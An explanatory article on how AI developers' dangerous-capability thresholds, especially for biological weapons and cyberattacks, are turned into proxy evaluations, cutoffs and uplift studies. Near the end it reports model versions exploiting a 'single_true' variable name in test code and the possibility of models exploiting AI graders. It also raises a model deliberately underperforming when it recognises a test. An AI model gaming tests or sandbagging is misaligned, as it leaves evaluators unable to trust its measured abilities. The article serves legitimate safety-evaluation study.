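# Turning Dangerous Capability Thresholds into Concrete Pass-or-Fail Evaluation Criteria

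## What capability thresholds are and why they need tests

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance which abilities would make its models dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic first published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The policies are largely voluntary, though California and the European Union now have rules that partly overlap with them.

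Capability thresholds concern very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers deal with biased answers or bad medical advice under other policies.

Each framework centres on a rule that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or stop. A capability threshold is a level of some dangerous ability, described in words, such as enough skill in biology to help an amateur make a known weapon.

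A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon needs no guard against people who ask it to. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, it had considered its models safe to release in these areas because of their own limitations. Once a model has the ability, the developer needs a different argument, based on filters, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. If a finding of "not reached" is wrong, the model is released without the protections that the framework would have required.

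### The thresholds of three developers

OpenAI's framework defines two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical model introduces a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". High capability calls for safeguards before release, and Critical capability calls for them during development as well. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, its framework requires it to "halt further development".

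In cybersecurity, OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would develop the framework further, but it was still applying this wording in September.

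Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. They are called CB-1 and CB-2 for short, though the policy uses only the long descriptions. The earlier policy used the labels CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

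Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers a model that gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than they would with the other resources available to them.

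| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 (known), CB-2 (novel) | High, Critical | One tracked and one critical level, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High, Critical | One critical level |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High, Critical | Two critical levels (acceleration, automation) |
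| Models that might act against their developers' intentions | One threshold | No threshold | One tracked level (stealth and situational awareness) |
| Manipulation of people | No threshold | No threshold | One critical level, marked exploratory |

Developers' planned responses to a crossed threshold also vary. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt. It requires deployment safeguards before external release, and in some cases before risky internal use, but expressly not for further development, when only the security of the weights matters. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections, including filters that screen for weapons requests. It commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations. The safeguards can also be as loosely defined as the thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch,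 complains that OpenAI does not generally specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, which leaves little commitment.

### A sentence on one side, a score on the other

Developers test a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold, but most tests yield a number, which can be hard to relate to the threshold. Suppose the threshold is that the model can "significantly help" a novice, and the model correctly answers 71% of a set of questions about laboratory work. Neither the threshold nor the test specifies what score would count as significant help. The novice might have found the same answers in a textbook, or the 29% that the model got wrong might include a step without which the whole project fails.

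On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a model called Astra. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities.

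Even this perfect score could not settle whether Astra had reached the threshold, because Astra might have seen material about those vulnerabilities in training and, more importantly, because the threshold concerns flaws that nobody has found yet. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system, Astra also discovered unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks. This evidence comes close to the wording of the threshold and makes the conclusion persuasive. But somebody still had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system stood for success against "many" critical systems. The announcement gives no score on any test at which the conclusion would have changed.

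The frameworks do allow for some numbers. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are performance levels fixed in advance to indicate that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The decision also rests on "holistic judgment". Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert opinion and should be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Neither framework publishes the figures. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

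Anthropic had decent reasons for dropping its prespecified evaluations in 2024. It argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks, or may trigger well below the level that matters. Judgment can correct for a bad test, but the people exercising it work for the company that built the model. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that Google's framework also relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

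### Why a promise to pause needs more

This looseness is tolerable for many safeguards. A developer that is unsure whether its model has reached CB-1 can switch on the filters anyway, though this inconveniences biologists somewhat. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

Halting training is a much bigger sacrifice, and how big depends on what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A company therefore has good reason to pause only if it expects its rivals to keep the same promise, and it can expect that only if it can tell when the promise requires them to pause.

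If a developer promises to stop at a certain amount of computing power, an auditor can use its records to show whether it kept the promise. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to stop once its model could "significantly help" a novice, because the developer also decides what counts as significant. This vagueness also hurts an honest developer, which may be well below the threshold but unable to prove it to a suspicious competitor. Anthropic's current commitments to delay, which replaced a stricter rule in 2026, depend partly on "clear evidence" about how capable other companies' models are, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

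### Counting computing power instead

The pause could instead be tied to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip actually performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. With 100,000 chips at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a 100-day run comes to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Legislators like such numbers because the developer can calculate them before the run begins, and an inspector with access to the hardware and its logs can check them afterwards. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

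The number of training operations is only loosely related to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations. Anthropic illustrates the pace of progress with a case in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. If efficiency did triple every year, a model as able as today's would need a third of the operations next year and a ninth the year after, so a fixed compute limit would allow increasingly capable models. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, and better tools can improve a model after its training has ended. A compute limit can also be too strict, because a very large model may be of no particular use to someone who wants to make a weapon, and a pause would then do little for safety.

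Capability thresholds have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They describe the abilities that would do the damage, so they track danger closely if the threat analysis behind them is sound. But they are hard to measure, for the reasons above.

Some policies have used both compute counts and capability tests. Under its 2024 rules, Anthropic carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. It used the compute count to decide when to test, and the test results to help decide what to do. That seems a sensible use of a crude measure, but it doesn't make the test results easier to interpret, which is the hard part.

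### From the threshold to a decision

The word "pass" causes needless confusion in this field. A model that "passes" a test of weapons knowledge could be dangerously capable, if passing means scoring high as on an exam, or reassuringly ignorant, if it means having nothing wrong as in a car inspection. Anthropic also writes of thresholds that "have been passed", meaning crossed. It is clearer to say that a model reaches or stays below a cutoff, the score at which a test result changes the conclusion.

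The first step is to turn threshold wording such as "significantly help" into a claim that evidence could refute. This requires a threat model, which describes who could cause what harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Evaluators cannot have anyone build a weapon to see whether it works, so they choose proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, and set a cutoff. They also need careful elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget and further training to draw out the model's full ability. Otherwise, a model can score low even though it has the dangerous capability.

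Evaluators must then decide what the score is evidence of. On a rule-out evaluation, a low score is good evidence that the model is below the threshold, but a high score is weak evidence either way. The reverse is true of a rule-in evaluation, where only a high score is good evidence, and it indicates that the model has crossed the threshold. As models improve, they reach the benchmark ceiling, where scores are so high that the test no longer distinguishes between models and evaluators need a harder one.

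Researchers still need to establish that the scores correspond to real help for people. They do this with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, and they check the cheaper tests against the results. When assessing whether a model can automate AI research, a developer can also look at how fast its own work is going. Someone then has to decide from all this evidence whether to stop training.

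## Turning a threshold's wording into a measurable claim

The *Issue Brief* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, compares six companies' thresholds for biological weapons. It finds that, with slight variations, a model reaches the threshold when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Anthropic's CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, is one version. Two evaluators could accept CB-1 and look at the same test results but still disagree about whether a model has reached it, because they had different people, comparisons or amounts of help in mind.

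### What each phrase leaves open

The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" in CB-1 covers both a microbiology graduate who has spent years in teaching laboratories and a civil engineer who has never held a pipette. OpenAI specifies a basic *relevant* background, which probably excludes the engineer. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a scientific or technical education, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. An evaluator also has to decide how many people work together, how much money they have, and whether to look at typical novices or exceptional ones. If a model is useless to 99 novices but helps the hundredth complete the whole task, the average result barely changes, yet that one success may be enough for a catastrophe.

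The word "help" in a threshold implies a comparison with what the same people could do without the model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research or tools. This choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer releases a model every year, and each one raises a novice's chance of success by a quarter over the model before. Each release is only a modest improvement on the previous year's tools, but after five releases the chance has roughly tripled. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and sees a fixed baseline year as a remedy, though it worries that a fixed year may become too inflexible as the world changes. For example, a fixed baseline could lead a developer to withhold a model when novices can already download an equally capable one for free,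 which would protect nobody.

The Forum counts specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction as help if they meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. By that definition, a model that saves six months for someone who would have succeeded anyway has helped, but an evaluator who counts only a higher chance of success would conclude that it hasn't. The result also depends on how long the attempt lasts. A model that makes no difference over a weekend could make a large one over a year, when the novice has time to try its advice and come back with the results, though a determined novice would also learn a good deal in a year without the model.

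"Significantly" is the hardest term to make measurable. A rise in the chance of success from 1% to 3% is a larger relative increase than a rise from 40% to 55%, but it adds 2 successes per hundred attempts rather than 15. The natural quantity for policy is expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. With 20 attempts in a decade, a rise from 1% to 3% takes the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.6. If access to the model also leads more people to try, the true increase is larger, but a test of novices' performance would not detect that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that even a relatively modest increase in the risk of such an attack should be a high priority, which suggests a lower bar than most readers would take from "significantly help".

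Whether a threshold says "or" or "and" can change how much help a model must give to meet it. Anthropic's earlier threshold, CBRN-3, covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so strong help at a single stage could have been enough. CB-1 says "create/obtain and deploy", which seems to require help that gets the novice all the way through deployment.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | To do what |
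|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (earlier) | People with basic science backgrounds, funding and up to a year | Online resources of 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (current) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Create or obtain, and deploy |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably produce and deploy |
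| Microsoft, Critical (for known weapons) | Low-skilled people | Not stated | Develop and deliver |

An evaluator who defined every term might end up with a claim like this: among pairs of science graduates with adequate funding, a year to work and no laboratory experience, the share that could complete every stage is at least five percentage points higher with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. These figures are illustrative. Evidence could in principle refute this claim, unlike the vague claim that a model would "significantly help". But nobody is going to run that experiment, so evaluators have to break the claim into parts they can test safely.

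### Finding the steps that stop most attempts

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for turning a threshold's wording into a measurable claim. Evaluators first establish which decision the test will inform. They then describe the threat, identify the abilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and set the level at which each ability becomes dangerous.

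Their worked example comes from cybersecurity. An official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried only about insiders, meaning developers who already work there. This shortens the list of abilities to test, and a worry about outsiders would require a different test. Insiders can program and they know the target, so help with coding or with scouting the network from outside would add little. They may not know how to move between machines without setting off the alarms, so the ability worth testing is whether the AI system can help them do that.

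For known weapons, Anthropic's threat model starts with individuals or small groups of modest means who want to commit mass murder, and who could kill many more people with a chemical or biological weapon. In this scenario, an AI model would raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic set radiological and nuclear weapons aside for now because access to materials limits their development more than knowledge does. Among chemical and biological weapons, it gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, because chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

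The next task is to divide the attempt into stages. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data, and then to physical material that somebody must grow and test. The Frontier Model Forum thinks evaluators should examine bottlenecks in generating and judging ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, design and troubleshooting, and release, as well as the ability to carry out biological research autonomously.

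For each bottleneck, the evaluator writes down what a model would have to do to remove it. Suppose most novices fail because their experiments go wrong and they can't tell why. A model removes this bottleneck only if it can find the fault from a confused beginner's description about as reliably as an experienced colleague could. Reciting the correct protocol would not be enough. Advice may not remove other bottlenecks. The Forum warns that information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials, and where access is the main bottleneck, a high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of danger.

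Nobody has much data on which stages stop most attempts, since attacks of this kind have been rare. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. A model that only gives written advice may change little if most novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, but it may be very dangerous if patient troubleshooting can make up for that lack. Evaluators who pick the wrong bottleneck can therefore misjudge the risk even if they measure it accurately.

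### Why one strong stage is not enough

The made-up example below gives the chance that a novice completes each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The last column is the product of the other four, which is the chance of completing all four stages.

| | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 50% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
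| Model perfects planning | 100% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| Model helps in the laboratory | 50% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Model does both | 100% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 5% |

A model that makes planning foolproof only doubles the overall chance of success, and further progress in planning can't raise it any higher. A model that gives mediocre laboratory advice raises the chance more, because most people fail at the laboratory stage. The gains also multiply, so a doubling at one stage and a fivefold rise at the other produce a tenfold rise overall, which an evaluator who looked at each stage separately might overlook.

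Real attempts are more complicated than this, because a novice can repeat a failed stage or take another route, and someone who completes the hardest stage is probably above average at the others.

Anthropic has seen strong results on parts of a task even when the whole task failed. In one of its trials, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on a detailed marking scheme, against 25% for those with only the internet, but every participant made critical failures. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model over three days judged that it substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process but still made errors that would stop many attackers from succeeding.

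These failures are only mildly reassuring. A real group would have months to find its mistakes, though it would also have to do the laboratory work, which is harder than writing a plan. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it was still significantly uncertain about how dangerous these models were. By August it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, according to a news item on Webull, a share-trading platform.

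### How precise the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the developer gives quantitative thresholds for its risk indicators, the measurable signs that a model has become dangerous. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less, which means the developer barely acknowledges the matter. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Frameworks scored better on thresholds described in words, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta sharing the top score of 50%.

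OpenAI earned some credit for including a number in its threshold for AI self-improvement. To meet the threshold, a model must deliver a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons has no comparable number.

Stelling and colleagues also found few threat models. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or pathways to harm, and the most detailed was xAI's five-step account of weapon development. No developer stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. This makes a word like "significantly" hard to define, because a developer that has not decided how much risk it will accept has no principled way to set a limit on how much help a model may give.

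The scores rate policy documents, so a company with careful internal tests but a terse policy would score badly. Developers also get credit for having a threshold at all, even one set far too high. The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite, but the newer wording of CB-1 is no more quantitative.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that the same version of Anthropic's policy did not clearly map its thresholds to specific tests or numerical cutoffs. It found the same for OpenAI. It also noted that Anthropic keeps a list of the specific weapons-related capabilities that concern it and shares the list only with selected organisations. Keeping the list secret is reasonable, since it could show an attacker where a model would be most useful, but the public therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic has a precise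 reading of its own threshold.

A threshold can include a number and still be a poor test of danger. For biology and chemistry, xAI's policy sets a target of its models answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The Future of Life Institute objects that xAI does not tie this figure to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard. The figure also measures how often the model refuses rather than what it knows. A model with expert knowledge of weapons could easily meet the target by declining to answer, and would become dangerous as soon as someone found a way around its refusals.

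### Fixed numbers or a reasoned case

Anthropic has given the fullest defence of not setting numerical criteria. When it dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, it argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It instead required a reasoned case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure. Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a drawback, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

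Others want firmer commitments. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, in addition to voluntary safeguards. Gekker and colleagues argue that a threshold should be clear enough for experts to agree whether a model's results exceed it. They want evaluators to settle disputes about its meaning while designing the test, because the same disputes do far more damage at the final assessment, when a release date may depend on the answer.

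Anthropic's argument is good for tests, because a benchmark can go out of date within months. It is much weaker for the claim the tests are supposed to check. The kind of person, the comparison and the time allowed don't become obsolete when a better benchmark appears. Anthropic's own threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, shows that a developer can define such terms without naming a test. Its footnotes describe a well-resourced team as, for example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. They define the comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the scale of harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse. CBRN-3 included a baseline year and a time limit, so it is odd that CB-1 has neither.

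Exact definitions also need revision. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to match the threat better. It has twice revised its threshold for automated AI research, which contains the most arithmetic, and admits that this one "has proven difficult to operationalize". One revision specified that it does not count as crossing the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. The arithmetic was worth the trouble because vaguer wording would have hidden this problem until the company had to make a decision.

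A well-defined threshold can still leave evaluators relying on judgment. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, that conclusion depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts, such as poor strategic judgment and badly calibrated technical guidance.

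### If-then thresholds for biological tools

Precision may be easier to achieve for specialised AI models, such as the biological tools described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the policy research institute RAND. These include models that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that participants in a workshop on governing biological risks from AI wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. They strongly supported "if-then" thresholds, which tie a concrete trigger to a response chosen in advance.

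*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026) examines the hazardous capabilities of these tools and the associated risk thresholds, and maps the capabilities to policy responses. Some of these responses are meant to help governments prepare before the capabilities arrive. Berke, Haydon and colleagues argue that no mechanism currently ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that existing rules cannot respond in near real time.

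The "if" half of such a rule should be easier to check than CB-1. When a tool predicts a single property of a protein, a laboratory can check the prediction against a measurement, and nobody has to guess how a beginner would use the tool. But such a narrow threshold also covers less. Design is only one step in making a weapon, and the people best able to use a specialised design tool probably already have training, so the rules apply more to novel weapons than to help for novices. This distinction would blur if a general-purpose model could run the tools for a novice, and evaluators would then have to test the model and the tools together.

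## Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Testing directly whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would mean having a novice try to make one with the model's help. That would be a crime in most countries, and it could start an epidemic if the novice succeeded. It would also take too long. Anthropic's earlier threshold allowed the novice up to a year, while developers now release new models every few months. The non-profit SecureBio got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

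Proxy tasks, such as finding the mistake in a failed experiment, avoid these problems because a model can finish many of them in hours without anyone getting hurt. But whoever uses them has to explain why a score on the safe task is evidence about the dangerous one.

### From quiz questions to laboratory work

Factual questions are the proxies that least resemble the dangerous task. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which a computer marks. It was designed to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a report by the research group Epoch AI on eight companies' tests, likens many of the questions to a science quiz. A model with a high score knows facts that a weapon-maker might need, but may not be able to apply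 them when an experiment goes wrong.

Troubleshooting questions come closer to that situation. Each of the 322 questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one, so blind guessing works about one time in sixteen at best. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider this test much more informative than WMDP because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. But virologists wrote the questions and knew which details mattered, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed may leave out the detail that would explain why.

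The research organisation FutureHouse built ProtocolQA by putting mistakes into published laboratory protocols. The model reads what happened when someone followed the faulty version and has to find the fix. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial mistakes resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down 52 protocols they had used themselves, and to alter several steps in any that came from a publication. The scientists then invented three errors for each protocol, which makes 156 questions with short written answers. A model can't find these protocols online, but it still doesn't have to notice that something has gone wrong, because the question describes the failure.

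Longer tasks test whether a model can put many steps together. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes long-form virology tasks as well as the two-day planning trial. Ho and Berg complain that Anthropic did not publish the marking scheme for the plans, so outsiders can't tell whether the points went to the steps that matter. They were especially puzzled by Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, a fivefold improvement in the plans. Participants without the model scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so the threshold was impossible to reach unless scores could exceed 100%. Even a complete plan would not show that its author could carry it out.

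Computational design tasks are scored against laboratory measurements instead of a marking scheme. One such test, from the company Dyno Therapeutics, involves AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. The model receives measurements of how well 5,000 variants of the virus's shell package their contents, and it predicts the results for 1,100 more. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order and about 0 if it guesses. A model can't do well just by sounding like an expert, but it also doesn't have to make the measurements itself or invent anything.

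Simulated laboratory work covers more of the job. As Turner reports in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and design checks on the results. This work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The test measures how much of it the model can do alone, including operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting data. However, a simulation can go wrong only in ways its designers allowed for, and this one assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility that a novice with modest means would not have.

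Physical tests with harmless materials remove the doubt about the simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory evidence that small proteins designed by the models bound to five chosen targets. The models only designed the proteins, so this result doesn't measure their practical skill. Evaluators can also have a robot carry out a model's written instructions, or watch novices attempt harmless laboratory work with a model's help, but trials with people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release.

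### The biology tests for GPT-6.2

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests that inform the High level from those that inform the Critical level, and lists some other assessments as informational only. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry, the same rating it had given GPT-6 Astra in September.

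At the High level, OpenAI worries about a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. It believes the main obstacle is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and the four High tests in its September card all measure the model's knowledge of these. At the Critical level, it worries about an expert who wants to make a new pathogen. It expects creative ideas and biological design to be important obstacles for the expert, and all four Critical tests concern design. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's September results. The percentages in brackets count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows.

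| Level | Test | What the model has to do | Cutoff | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology Capabilities Test | Pick all the true statements about a laboratory problem | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| High | ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correct an error in a published protocol | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
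| High | TroubleshootingBench | Correct an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | AAV packaging | Rank variants of a virus shell | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Critical | SHP2 function | Predict how small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Critical | Coronavirus cell entry | Predict which animals' cells a bat coronavirus could enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria, and in its host's plasmids | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

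OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution, because three of the four High scores reached their cutoffs. One of the three did so only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. None of the Critical scores reached its cutoff.

OpenAI chose low-risk organisms and materials for the Critical tests. SHP2 is an ordinary human protein. The coronavirus measurements came from stripped-down viruses that cannot reproduce, and the phage infects only bacteria. OpenAI also had unpublished data for the last three tests, so the answers could not have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the same four design tests for a life-sciences model released in October.

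*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the system card, notes that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the High tests and improved slightly overall on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

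SecureBio's own results were also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra and nearly three times the virologists' average. It also improved modestly on questions about human pathogens, but did worse on questions about molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. Another test requires a model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. With its safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra built versions that achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance, so at least one worked better than the original.

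Turner highlights two new tests that OpenAI calls exploratory, in addition to Sequitur's simulated laboratory. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly. This stops the model from relying on memory, but the sample is very small. If each result counted as one yes-or-no forecast, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more of the 21 right about one time in ten.

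In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to develop a new method for predicting something in computational biology, such as protein stability. The method's accuracy and novelty are graded separately. OpenAI hopes to measure scientific creativity, which could lead people to dangerous research that nobody has thought to test for. But a model could be good at inventing prediction methods without having any good ideas about pathogens.

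OpenAI also tested for such ideas more directly by having two leading experts in pandemic science try to get information about new and existing biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. OpenAI has not published the details because they could draw attention to dangerous ideas, but the experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is somewhat reassuring because the exercise hardly relied on a proxy. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, whereas the Critical threshold is about helping an expert, who would know what to ask next.

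Anthropic's 2025 tests of whether its models could help with advanced biological research included creative biology tasks from SecureBio and short computational tasks from the company Faculty.ai, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

### When a score is evidence about the real task

A proxy task supports a conclusion about weapons only if it depends on the same abilities as the real task. A model that fails a fair test of an ability the real task requires is unlikely to be much help with that part of the task. A model that does well has that ability but may lack the others the task requires. Ho and Berg conclude that poor results on biology benchmarks are a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good results are highly ambiguous.

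A low score is reassuring only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, GPT-6 Astra had to work out which of five similar proteins would bind to a target, and it scored 0%. Two months later, OpenAI reported that proteins designed by GPT-6 models seemed to bind to their targets in the laboratory. Both results can be true because a designer can propose many proteins and needs only one to work, while the test used candidates that were deliberately hard to tell apart. It would have been wrong to conclude from the 0% that the model could not help design such proteins.

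The same test also had a flaw that could have raised scores. Exactly one of the five proteins was a true binder. OpenAI did not tell the model this, but some interim versions worked it out from a variable name in the test's software that contained "single_true". A model that knows this can guess the right answer 20% of the time without any knowledge of proteins, and the old cutoff was 30%.

OpenAI retired a second test, in which a model designed DNA sequences to attract certain proteins, because the grading relied on other AI models' estimates of how well each design would work. A model could get a better score by exploiting the graders' mistakes, even if its designs would do no better in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra's score was far from the cutoff, but OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a better score reflected real improvement. It now prefers to compare predictions with experimental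 results.

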